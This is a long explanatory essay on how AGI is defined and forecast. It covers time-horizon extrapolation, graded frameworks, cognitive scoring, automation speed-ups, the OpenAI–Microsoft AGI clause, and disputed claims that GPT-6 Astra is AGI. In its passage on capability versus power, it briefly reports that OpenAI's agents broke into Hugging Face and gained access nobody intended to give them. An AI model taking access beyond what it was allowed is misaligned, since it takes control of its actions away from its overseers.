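
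ARC-AGI-3 shows that a model can get through a game with the help of well-managed notes, but it doesn't test whether notes can replace months of experience with the same clients. Patel himself guessed that by about 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person does in any white-collar work. So even someone who considers on-the-job learning the main obstacle can expect AI to overcome it long before 2041.

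AI also needs far more examples than people do. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 language model, on 15 trillion tokens, roughly 150,000 times as many. Once trained, however, models can learn a good deal from a few examples in a prompt. The ARC-AGI-1 test measures this with puzzles that typically give about three worked examples. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% in December 2024, at great expense, and newer models have come close to full marks. A company pays to train a model once and can then use it for millions of jobs, so the inefficiency matters most in fields with few records to train on.

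Evidence of AI progress is weakest for physical work. Language models can learn from billions of pages of text, but nobody has a comparable record of the forces and movements involved in fixing a pipe. Robots also have to cope with slippery objects and bad lighting, and their mistakes can injure people. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, where AI systems attempted 50 household tasks in a simulated home, the winner scored about 26%, including credit for partly finished tasks. Although that result is a year old and comes from a simulation, it suggests that forecasts for machines doing every occupation should be much later than those for AI doing office work.

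AGI would require closing all of these gaps, which is less likely than closing any one of them. Suppose coping with unfamiliar situations, learning on the job, learning from few examples and physical skill each have an 80% chance of reaching human level by the end of 2041. If the chances are independent, the chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Someone can therefore be optimistic about each ability and still think AGI will probably come later. Leaving out physical skill raises the figure to about 51%.

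The best reply is that the chances are probably not independent. Very capable AI researchers might solve several of the problems at about the same time, and better memory would probably help with unfamiliar situations too. If the four abilities always arrived together, the probability of getting all four would be 80%. A late forecast therefore requires at least one ability that is essential to AGI and hard to achieve through the kind of progress that delivers the others. Physical skill is the best candidate, but most current definitions of AGI exclude it.

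### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a different reason to expect slow change. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products that use them, and adopting those products. Researchers can publish a better method in weeks. Turning it into a dependable product takes longer, and organisations may need decades to reorganise their work around it.

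Their main historical example is electricity. Factory owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came about 40 years after the first power stations, once owners had redesigned buildings and production lines to put a motor wherever they needed one. Owners also had to retrain workers and manage them differently.

Slow adoption can be sensible where mistakes are dangerous. Hundreds of US hospitals used a program from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When independent researchers tested the program at one hospital system, they found that it missed two thirds of cases. A hospital that has seen this happen will want long trials before it trusts a more powerful system. Narayanan and Kapoor add that slow adoption can hold back invention, because AI has to learn some work from experience in real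 workplaces.

How much this delays AGI depends on the definition:

| Definition | What has to happen | Would slow adoption delay it? |
|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties | A system matches the median adult on tests | Hardly |
| AI Impacts' HLMI | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Only if AI needs workplace experience to learn |
| AI Futures Project's superhuman AI researcher | An AI company would choose it over its best people | Hardly, since one company is enough |
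| LEAP's AGI | A product on the market outperforms leading professionals | Partly, since companies must build the product |
| Ord's transformative AI | Scientific and technological progress doubles in speed | Yes |

Under most of these definitions, AGI could exist for years before most workplaces changed. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore make a strong case that economic transformation will come late, but a weaker one that AGI will. Reading "AGI by 2035" as a claim that most office workers will be out of a job by then adds a second forecast, about adoption.

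AI may also spread faster than electricity did. It reaches people through computers they already own, and an agent that can use ordinary office software does not need a redesigned building. The agent could do much of the setup itself, such as connecting databases and writing instructions for staff. Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, more than the 4% most forecasters had expected, though without large effects on GDP or employment so far. New companies could build their work around AI from the start and take customers from older ones. This would be much harder in medicine or law, where a new company needs the same licences as an old one and regulators can require a person to sign off on the work.

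## The case that AGI is a matter of degree

AI systems can be more or less capable in depth (how well they do a task), breadth (how many kinds of task they can do), and autonomy (how far they can work without supervision). A chess program that beats every human player has great depth but almost no breadth. A chatbot that can discuss any subject but needs correcting every few minutes has great breadth but little depth.

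AI is also improving at different speeds in different areas. Models can now solve very hard mathematics problems, but nobody has shown that one can learn a job over several months as an ordinary employee does. Setting a single threshold for AGI therefore means choosing how much depth, breadth and autonomy to require. People who see AGI as a matter of degree argue that nothing about the technology settles this choice, and that AI will cross different reasonable thresholds years apart, so AGI has no definite arrival year.

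### One curve, several dates

Even a forecaster who relies on one measure has to choose a line. METR's time horizon reduces a system's ability to a single number, the length of task it completes at a given success rate. If the horizon is *h* hours today and doubles every *d* months, it reaches a task of *T* hours after

d × log₂(T / h) months

In May 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of an early Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The table starts from that figure and, for people who want more dependable work, from an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. Starting from Naam's figure of about four hours instead would bring the 80% dates forward by six to eleven weeks. All these dates are calculated from the starting figures and are not forecasts.

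| Horizon in May 2026 | Doubling time | A working week (40 hours) | A working month (167 hours) | A working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, at 50% success | 4 months | October 2026 | Mid-2027 | September 2028 |
| 16 hours, at 50% success | 7 months | February 2027 | Spring 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| 3.1 hours, at 80% success | 4 months | Summer 2027 | Spring 2028 | Mid-2029 |
| 3.1 hours, at 80% success | 7 months | Mid-2028 | Autumn 2029 | Late 2031 |

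The dates run from October 2026, which has already passed, to late 2031. Two people who agree about METR's measurements and the doubling time could still give dates almost three years apart if one requires AI to complete week-long tasks half the time and the other requires it to complete year-long tasks 80% of the time. Using a doubling time of seven months instead of METR's unrounded 196 days also adds about five months to the wait in the last row.

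The curve has no break at 40 hours or at 2,000. Going from one to the other takes about two years at the faster rate and a little over three at the slower one. That gap hardly mattered when every definition of AGI seemed half a century away, but it matters a great deal to someone choosing between 2028 and 2031. The horizon also covers mainly software and research tasks. A definition that includes other work requires more choices about what to count, which is one reason survey answers shift by decades when the wording changes.

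### Levels instead of a line

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, proposed the best-known graded scheme, which they call Levels of AGI. Their team at Google DeepMind included Shane Legg. They compared nine existing definitions and drew six principles from them:

- A definition should depend on what a system can do, and not on how it does it. A system therefore needs neither consciousness nor human-like thinking.
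- It should require both breadth and good performance.
- It should cover cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but leave out physical ones.
- A demonstration that a system can do the work should be enough, because laws or public opinion may keep a capable system out of use.
- The test tasks should resemble things people value in real life, even when such tasks are harder to score.
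- The definition should mark stages on the way to AGI instead of a single endpoint.

The scheme grades performance by comparison with people and divides breadth into narrow and general. The examples date from 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | People doing small online tasks for a computer system |
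| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

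The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question. A system's English writing, for example, is compared only with that of literate adults who are fluent in English. This makes the competent level harder to reach than the median in Burnell and colleagues' later framework, which compares systems with a broad sample of adults. Most adults cannot do calculus, so a system could beat the median adult at it and still be worse than the median adult who can.

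A system's overall level depends on how it performs on most tasks. Morris and colleagues judged that the chatbots of 2023 were already competent at short essays and simple programming but only emerging at most other tasks, which made them "Emerging AGI". They place most earlier definitions of AGI at the competent level and the one in OpenAI's charter at the exceptional level. The computer scientists Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI, and Morris and colleagues place their definition at the emerging level. Someone using that definition and someone using OpenAI's could therefore agree about every system's abilities and still disagree about whether AGI existed.

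Using levels still requires choosing a threshold for each one. Morris and colleagues say a system has to reach a level on a very high percentage of tasks, but probably not all of them. They do not specify the exact figure or which tasks to include, and they did not build a benchmark. Suppose, purely for illustration, that at the end of 2026 the best system matches the median skilled adult on 70% of cognitive tasks, and that each year AI masters half of those that remain. It reaches 80% in 2027, 90% in 2028, 95% in 2029 and 99% in late 2031. Requiring 99% instead of 90% delays "Competent AGI" by more than three years, with no change in the forecast of what AI can do.

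The scheme is also crude about breadth. It classes as narrow both a program that only plays Go and one that can do all of a law firm's work and nothing else. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades generality more finely, and also grades systems on autonomy, the complexity of the goals they can pursue, and efficacy, which is how much they can change their surroundings. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) also treats agency as a matter of degree, on five dimensions that include learning and staying consistent over time.

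### Autonomy is partly a human decision

Morris and colleagues keep autonomy on a separate scale because people decide how much of it to allow. The scale starts with a person doing everything. At successive levels, AI serves as a tool, a consultant used on request, an equal collaborator, and an expert that leads the work while a person gives guidance. At the top level, it acts by itself. A more capable system makes the higher levels possible, but its owner may still prefer a lower one. For example, people learning to drive will need a car that doesn't drive itself, even when cars can drive themselves everywhere.

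Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt their autonomy scale from the one engineers use for self-driving cars. At level 1, a system automates a single task and a person directly oversees the rest. At level 3, it does most tasks independently but needs a person for critical decisions, and at level 5 it does everything without oversight. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider level 5 a desirable goal only if developers have limited the system's abilities, contained its effects and made sure it reliably does what people want.

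Their efficacy scale combines how much influence a system has with where it has it. A system that can only observe scores 0. Otherwise the score follows a simple pattern:

efficacy = influence + environment − 1

Influence is scored from 1 (constrained) to 3 (comprehensive). The environment scores 1 if it is a simulation, 2 if the system affects the world only through people, and 3 if the system acts on physical objects directly. A system with constrained influence over physical objects gets a combined score of 3, the same as one with intermediate influence that works through people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the scores as rough guides for assessing risk.

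The same model can score very differently depending on its tools and surroundings. A financial model that recommends trades has much larger effects when a bank lets it carry them out, although its abilities haven't changed. This is a problem for definitions such as OpenAI's, which requires "highly autonomous systems". A company whose model outperformed people at nearly all valuable work could truthfully say it did not have AGI if it required an employee to approve each of the model's decisions.

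### A score out of 100

Another approach is to give AI the kinds of tests psychologists give people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides cognition into ten domains, following the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which groups human mental abilities by how people's test results correlate. Each domain counts for 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

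| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Both models scored zero on the tests for storing memories, which include recalling yesterday's conversation and following a formatting rule learned earlier in the week. Each scored 4 for retrieval because it could quickly access what it learned in training, but neither earned any points for avoiding made-up facts.

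Hendrycks and colleagues did not score any model newer than GPT-5, so 57% is a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026. Scoring also involves judgement, because the definition describes tasks instead of fixing a set of questions, and people may grade a system by hand. The lack of fixed questions makes it harder for a company to train a model on the answers, but two graders could give the same model different scores.

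The total score can rise quickly while one domain makes no progress. GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points more, but none of those points came from storing memories. If that domain stayed at zero, the total could never exceed 90%, however fast everything else improved. A straight line through the two totals would reach 100% in early 2029, but the date of AGI under this definition may depend mainly on when somebody solves the memory problem, which the overall rate of progress does little to predict.

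Hendrycks and colleagues warn about this themselves. A system that scored 90% but could not store memories would have to relearn its user's circumstances in every conversation. Another system could reach the same total by getting nine points in each domain, and it would be useful for very different work.

Other ways of combining the domains separate the two systems but cause problems of their own. The geometric mean multiplies the ten results, each expressed as a fraction, and takes the tenth root. It gives the even system 90% and the one with amnesia zero, because one of its results is zero. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero too, so this measure would not show any of the progress between them. A blind mathematician would score close to zero for visual processing, which would sharply lower her overall score, but nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence. No formula for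 combining scores can determine whether a weakness is disabling, because that depends on the work and on what help is available.

Even the equal weights are a choice. If storing memories counted for 20 points and the other domains shared the remaining 80 equally, GPT-5 would score about 51%. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable and recommend publishing a system's full profile of scores alongside its total.

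### Profiles, and the problem of tools

Burnell and colleagues make a system's profile of abilities the main result. Their framework has ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these at once. Evaluators would give a system many tasks for each faculty, have a large sample of people do the same tasks under the same conditions, and report the percentage of people the system outperformed on each faculty.

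The tasks should be private, so that models cannot learn the answers in training, and an independent group should check the tasks and the results. Burnell and colleagues think today's benchmarks are not good enough for this, with large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. The profiles they print are of imaginary systems. Their framework is therefore a plan for measuring progress towards AGI and has not yet shown how close any real system is.

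A profile still needs a threshold before anyone can call a system AGI. Burnell and colleagues describe two natural candidates, which are beating the median person and reaching the 99th percentile, in each case on all ten faculties. Both are harder to meet than they sound. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (½ to the tenth power) would be above the median on all of them. The real share is larger because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Still, many people would fall short of the median on at least one faculty, so even the median standard is a demanding definition of human-level AI.

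These frameworks also treat tools differently. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because that is what people will use. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that tools and workarounds disguise weaknesses. For example, companies use very long prompts to make up for missing long-term memory, which is expensive and works poorly for tasks that build on weeks of experience. A model with a good system of notes could get credit for memory under the first approach, while the second would consider whether the notes might be hiding a lack of it. GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much this choice can matter.

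### Do AI abilities rise together?

The case for degrees would be weaker if a single general ability determined how well AI does at everything, because AI would then probably cross different thresholds at about the same time. Psychologists have argued over a similar idea since 1904, when Charles Spearman proposed that one factor, called *g*, explains why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The main factor usually accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores.

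In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked for the same thing in AI by treating models as test-takers. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025. Many scores were missing, so his main analysis uses the 19 models with scores on all five core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

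He put the scores on a common scale and calculated the correlation between each pair of benchmarks. He then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. Each of the five benchmarks contributes one unit of variation, so the general factor's share is

λ₁ / 5 = 4.50 / 5 = 90%

where λ₁, the largest eigenvalue of the table of correlations, is the variation that the weighted sum captures. By this measure, AI has a much stronger general factor than people do.

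Part of the reason is that newer models are better at everything. Similarly, height and vocabulary are closely related among children of different ages because both increase with age. To correct for this, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model scored above or below that line. The general factor's share fell to 77%, which is still far more than chance would produce. An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, which he cites, found about 66% across 591 models.

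He also compared models released around the same time. The factor explained 92% of the variation among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven from the next six months. On a set of four benchmarks, it explained only 64% among four models released after reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Krakauer takes the decline as a sign that companies had stopped following the same approach and begun to specialise.

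That conclusion rests on very few models. The decline could also have come from models scoring near the top of the benchmarks, where much of the remaining difference between them is noise, which weakens correlations. Krakauer saw hints of a second factor separating models that reason at length from those that mainly recall what they know. But when he compared his results with randomly shuffled data, he could not confirm a second factor in any group, and the four newest models were too few to test.

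His claim that AI skills trade off against each other is weaker still. After he removed the general factor, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. But the general factor was almost a plain average of the five benchmarks, and the remainders after subtracting an average must add up to zero. If they vary about equally, that alone makes the average correlation among five tests about −0.25. The groupings are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate science, and school arithmetic with programming, so models do seem to differ in kind as well as in overall strength.

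A strong general factor would not show that AI is equally close to the human level in every area. Krakauer's method measures how much models differ from one another, not how far they are from people. If GPT-4, GPT-5 and every other model scored zero for storing memories, those scores would not vary and so could not affect the result. Models could improve together on all the usual benchmarks while sharing a weakness that made them unfit for most jobs. Krakauer's results therefore suggest that AI may meet several exam-like definitions of AGI in quick succession, but not that it would meet one requiring long-term memory soon afterward.

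### AGI without a milestone

In *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay in AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no level of general capability has special significance, so a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give nobody a reason to act differently. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Manhattan Project scientists could be certain they had succeeded, because a nuclear explosion is unmistakable, and the bomb affected the world at once. Narayanan and Kapoor expect neither to be true of AGI.

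They divide definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a serious flaw in each. Some definitions depend on AI's effects, such as outperforming people at most valuable work, but these effects depend on what people allow as well as on the system. For example, medical research involves experiments on patients, and society should not let AI run large ones by itself, however capable it becomes. Others depend on whether a system understands and reasons as people do, which is hard to observe from outside. The most common kind relies on test results, but companies can train systems to pass tests without making them useful.

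When OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen called it AGI, while others saw little improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the two sides had different kinds of work in mind. A model that can search the web and run programs may be excellent at comparing products but unable to manage a project in which mistakes have serious consequences. They expect AI to become good enough to automate most tasks at very different times in different industries, so there may be no single year in which AGI arrives for everyone.

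AI companies also have reasons to announce AGI early, and a vague threshold makes such an announcement easy to defend. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the companies have loudly promised AGI, and that their market share, their ability to recruit and perhaps their valuations depend on seeming to lead.

Their argument is persuasive about announcements but less so about capability. They judge a milestone by its effects on the world, and they expect those effects to take decades because businesses adopt new technology slowly. Someone could accept all of that and still regard the first machine to match human thinking as a historic achievement. Burnell and colleagues prefer profiles to a single score, but they still call a system with all human cognitive capabilities a "philosophical milestone".

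Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability, what a system can do, from power, what people let it do. They argue that companies and governments can keep even very capable AI under human control by limiting its power, so no level of capability makes losing control inevitable. The distinction is useful, and it matches Morris and colleagues' decision to grade autonomy separately. But people don't always control how much power a system has. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, they gained access nobody had meant to give them. More capable systems will probably be better at finding such openings, which would make power depend partly on capability.

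They concede that some of AI's effects could be sudden if it became able to improve itself without limit, and they support early-warning systems for that possibility. They add that AGI could arrive long before or long after self-improvement. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that the order is uncertain, and list several other kinds of AI that could come before or after AGI, including AI that can carry out its own research and development, AI that can design and produce a pandemic virus, and AI that can attack power grids. A government preparing for any of these would need to watch for that particular ability, since it might appear in a system with a low overall score.

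## The case that a threshold still matters

Defenders of a threshold can accept that AI's abilities improve gradually. They mainly argue that its effects may not grow gradually, because the last few tasks AI learns could matter far more than earlier ones.

### Smooth progress, sudden effects

Suppose AI takes over a share *f* of the work in a project and does it *s* times as fast as people, who do the rest at their usual speed. If the tasks follow one after another, the whole project goes faster by

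speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much one faster part speeds up a whole machine. With AI that works 100 times as fast as people, it gives these results:

| Share of the work AI does | Speed-up | Share of the project's time that goes on human work |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 99% |
| 90% | 9 times | 92% |
| 99% | 50 times | 50% |
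| 99.9% | 91 times | 9% |
| 100% | 100 times | None |

Automating the first half of the work doubles the speed, and so does automating the last 1%. The last 1% also limits how many projects a company can run. With 99% of the work automated, every 100 hours of work still take an hour of a person's time, so a company with a fixed staff can do at most 100 times as much as before. With all of it automated, the company can run as many projects as it has chips for.

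The effect could be larger still in AI research, which produces better AI. As long as AI does only a fixed share *f* of the research and people do the rest, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − *f*), however fast AI becomes. At 90% automation, the limit is tenfold. If AI does all the research, the speed-up equals *s*, AI's speed relative to people's, which rises with each new generation of AI.

An invented example shows the difference between automating 90% of AI research and automating all of it. Suppose people alone would need 12 months to develop each generation of AI. AI starts out twice as fast as people at its share of the research, and each new generation doubles that speed. If 90% of the research is automated, the first ten generations take about 23 months and the next ten take another 12 months. If all of it is automated, the first ten take just under 12 months and the next ten take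 less than half a day.

The half-day figure is not believable, because something other than people would slow the research first, most obviously the computing power for experiments. Suppose human work and waiting for experiments each account for 10% of the original time, and AI can speed up neither. Research could then go at most five times faster, and removing the human work would raise that limit only to ten times. Full automation of research would still matter, but it would not necessarily start a runaway process.

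The formula also describes a steep but continuous rise. Suppose AI does 90% of the work today and learns to do half of the remaining tasks each year. The speed-up then rises from 9 to 17, 29 and 45 over three years, which is fast but gives plenty of warning. But if the last 10% all depends on one missing ability, such as learning on the job, the speed-up could stay at 9 for years and then reach 100 soon after somebody solves that problem. The argument for a threshold is therefore much stronger if the remaining tasks share an obstacle.

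Companies would probably also reorganise their work before AI could do all of it. If running tests became almost free but expert judgement stayed expensive, they might run thousands of tests and consult experts less often. Some of the gains would then come before full automation, so the final step to it would add less.

### A heap of sand

An ancient Greek puzzle shows that "heap" has no exact boundary. If taking one grain from a heap of sand always leaves a heap, then by repeating that reasoning we must conclude that a single grain is a heap too. Yet everyone agrees that a lorry-load of sand is a heap and three grains are not.

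The term "AGI" can be meaningful without an exact boundary, just as "adult" and "bald" are. A pocket calculator is clearly not AGI, and a system that outperformed the best people at every cognitive task clearly would be. Critics who call the term meaningless because nobody can name the exact moment AGI arrives are therefore asking too much of it.

Some philosophers handle vague words by calling a statement definitely true only if it is true wherever one might reasonably draw the line. AGI would then definitely exist once a system met every reasonable definition, and definitely not exist while no system met any of them. Forecasters could give two dates instead of one, the first for when a system will meet at least one reasonable definition and the second for when a system will meet them all.

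An important difference between AGI and a heap of sand is that AI's abilities have no agreed order. People who disagree about whether a pile of sand is a heap can usually agree on which of two piles is bigger, and adding sand will eventually satisfy them both. But better mathematics will never persuade someone who thinks AGI requires lasting memory.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) raises this problem about three well-known approaches, which grade AI by its performance, by psychological tests or by how efficiently it learns: "These are not three estimates of one quantity. They are three quantities." The paper compares AGI to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, which are found in politics, art and morality. People keep arguing about such concepts because applying the word also expresses a value judgement, which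 more evidence cannot settle. If AGI is like that, it could remain unclear for a long time whether AI counts as AGI, and forecasting when that will become clear may be of little use.

### Lines in contracts and rules

A vague term becomes a practical problem when money or legal duties depend on it, as they did for Microsoft and OpenAI for almost seven years. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the problem from July 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once AGI existed. OpenAI's charter defined AGI by economic output but did not explain how anyone would establish that a system met the definition.

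Under the companies' 2023 agreement, according to press reports, OpenAI would instead have achieved AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion. That is easier to check than the charter's definition, but profit is a poor measure of ability because it also depends on competition. A weaker system with no competitors might reach the target, while a brilliant one might miss it because competitors forced prices down.

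In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to confirm any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft (2025) said that OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with it until the panel did so. Microsoft would also keep its exclusive rights until AGI, but it would lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods when the panel confirmed AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. The panel was a sensible addition because OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early and Microsoft from delaying it.

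The companies said in February 2026 that the definition of AGI and the process were unchanged, but they dropped both from the terms they announced in April. According to Microsoft (2026), OpenAI's payments now run through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a fixed total, and Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison inferred that the clause was gone, and The Decoder reported this as fact. In September OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed that AGI no longer had contractual effect and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", in remarks quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Malik (2026), in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, reported another revision in July, but the change it describes, the end of Microsoft's exclusive access, was already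 part of the April agreement.

Two companies with strong reasons to agree on a workable test for AGI first tried using a sum of money, then a panel's judgment. They finally replaced AGI with calendar dates and a cap on payments. They still needed thresholds, but found these more workable than AGI.

Lawmakers have a harder task, because they cannot renegotiate with everyone a law affects. In Scientific American, the computer scientist Pei Wang says that writing a regulation to fit every definition of AGI is "simply impossible". A law can instead apply from an event that is easy to observe. The European Commission's powers to evaluate a model, for example, begin once the model is on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). But that is too late for any danger that arises while a company is still testing a model.

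AI companies' safety policies set thresholds for particular abilities, such as automated AI research in Anthropic's policy. A model reaches OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity when it can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. GPT-6 Astra was the first to reach it. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing and limited the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. This is good evidence that a threshold can change what a company does even if it doesn't measure general intelligence.

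### Has AGI already arrived?

In early 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, four academics at the University of California San Diego, argued in a Nature comment that large language models are already AGI. According to Johnson's account for the university, they define general intelligence by breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and by strong performance within each.

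They reject requirements that individual people do not meet. No one knows everything, and people have false memories, so occasional invented facts should not disqualify a machine. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, so physical skill should not be essential. They also treat autonomy as separate from intelligence.

Chen and his colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation. In a Turing test reported in March 2025, judges identified GPT-4.5 as human 73% of the time, much more often than they identified the real people as human. The second tier includes gold-medal performance in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. Chen and his colleagues say the best models have reached the first two tiers, and that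 this is enough for general intelligence: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

They make a strong case against anyone who expects AGI to be perfect. But the heap puzzle shows a weakness in their reasoning. A person can lack any one of several abilities and still be intelligent, but it does not follow that a system can lack many of them at once and still be intelligent. *Turing cycles* (2026), a short reply on a philosophy blog, also objects to their move from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term people adopted for something beyond ordinary AI. It describes human-level intelligence as a "grab bag of abilities" that AI has in one sense and lacks in another.

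In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, whether AGI was five, ten or twenty years away. Huang replied, "I think it's now." He was applying a commercial test, which was whether AI could create a company worth a billion dollars. Fortune (2026) attributes that definition to Huang, but TechSpot quotes him as telling Fridman, "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever." This suggests that Fridman had set the figure, and that a company worth that much for only a few weeks would be enough.

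The Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived'* reports that Huang announced in September that "AGI has arrived", this time crediting Astra. If AGI already existed in March, a model released in September cannot have created it. Fortune notes that Huang did not mention the billion-dollar test in his new post. The analyst Gil Luria told the magazine that Astra could theoretically build such a company, but that this remains "a hypothetical" until one person with an AI model, or an agent alone, has done it. Huang also pointed out in the post that OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's hardware.

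Brockman was more guarded when OpenAI released Astra. He said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to judge whether Astra qualified. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he also said AGI had come in bits and pieces, not in the one big moment he had originally predicted.

OpenAI did not show that Astra met the definition of AGI in its own charter. *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, from techtrenches.dev, points out that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. The omission does not prove that Astra did badly. Even a high score would not have shown that Astra met the definition, because GDPval tests single tasks and most jobs involve months of connected work.

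The ARC Prize Foundation had the best opportunity to call Astra AGI, since the model had nearly perfected the foundation's ARC-AGI-3 games using OpenAI's context tools. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability "to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can." With those tools, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of the levels. The foundation had expected people to stay ahead on that measure. But the measure leaves out cost. Astra's best run cost almost $19,000, while the foundation paid human testers about $13 per game attempted.

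The foundation still declined to call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals that the real world often lacks. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The foundation had said when it launched the games that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard after seeing the result. Under this definition, tests can show that an AI falls short of AGI, but no finite set of them can show that it can learn *any* skill.

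| Who | What counts as AGI | Has it arrived? |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and his colleagues | Breadth and depth comparable to an individual person's | Yes, by early 2026 |
| Huang, March 2026 | Creating a billion-dollar company, even briefly | Yes |
| Huang, September 2026 | No test mentioned | Yes, with Astra |
| Brockman | His own judgement | Yes, in bits and pieces |
| ARC Prize | Learning any human skill as efficiently as people do | Not enough evidence |

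### Milestones and explicit criteria

One way to avoid the dispute is to replace AGI with several named milestones, as the AI Futures Project does with its automated coder, superhuman AI researcher and AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. Unlike the grades in Levels of AGI, these milestones mark points at which something outside the system might change, such as whether a company still needs programmers.

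Such milestones are also vague, but people who disagree about whether AI research still needs humans can look at staffing, experiments and results in a single industry. They may have to agree on whether memory matters more than mathematics before they can settle a disagreement about AGI. The disadvantage of using several milestones is that they don't provide a single date to plan around.

Aguilera Briones keeps the word AGI but proposes judging each definition by five criteria, rated low, partial or high. There is no total score, because a total would hide the reasons for disagreement. Huang's billion-dollar test, which Aguilera Briones did not rate, shows how the criteria work:

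| Criterion | How the billion-dollar test does |
|---|---|
| Competent judges could agree on whether a system has passed | Partly, because a company's value is measurable but the test does not say who measures it, or when |
| The definition requires breadth, across fields chosen beforehand or in unfamiliar conditions | Badly, because one popular product might be enough |
| It is clear whether the system must set its own goals | Badly, because the test does not say how much a person may help |
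| The standard of comparison is exact | Well, because a billion dollars is a definite sum |
| The same rule gives comparable results over time | Partly, because inflation and stock-market booms make it easier to pass |

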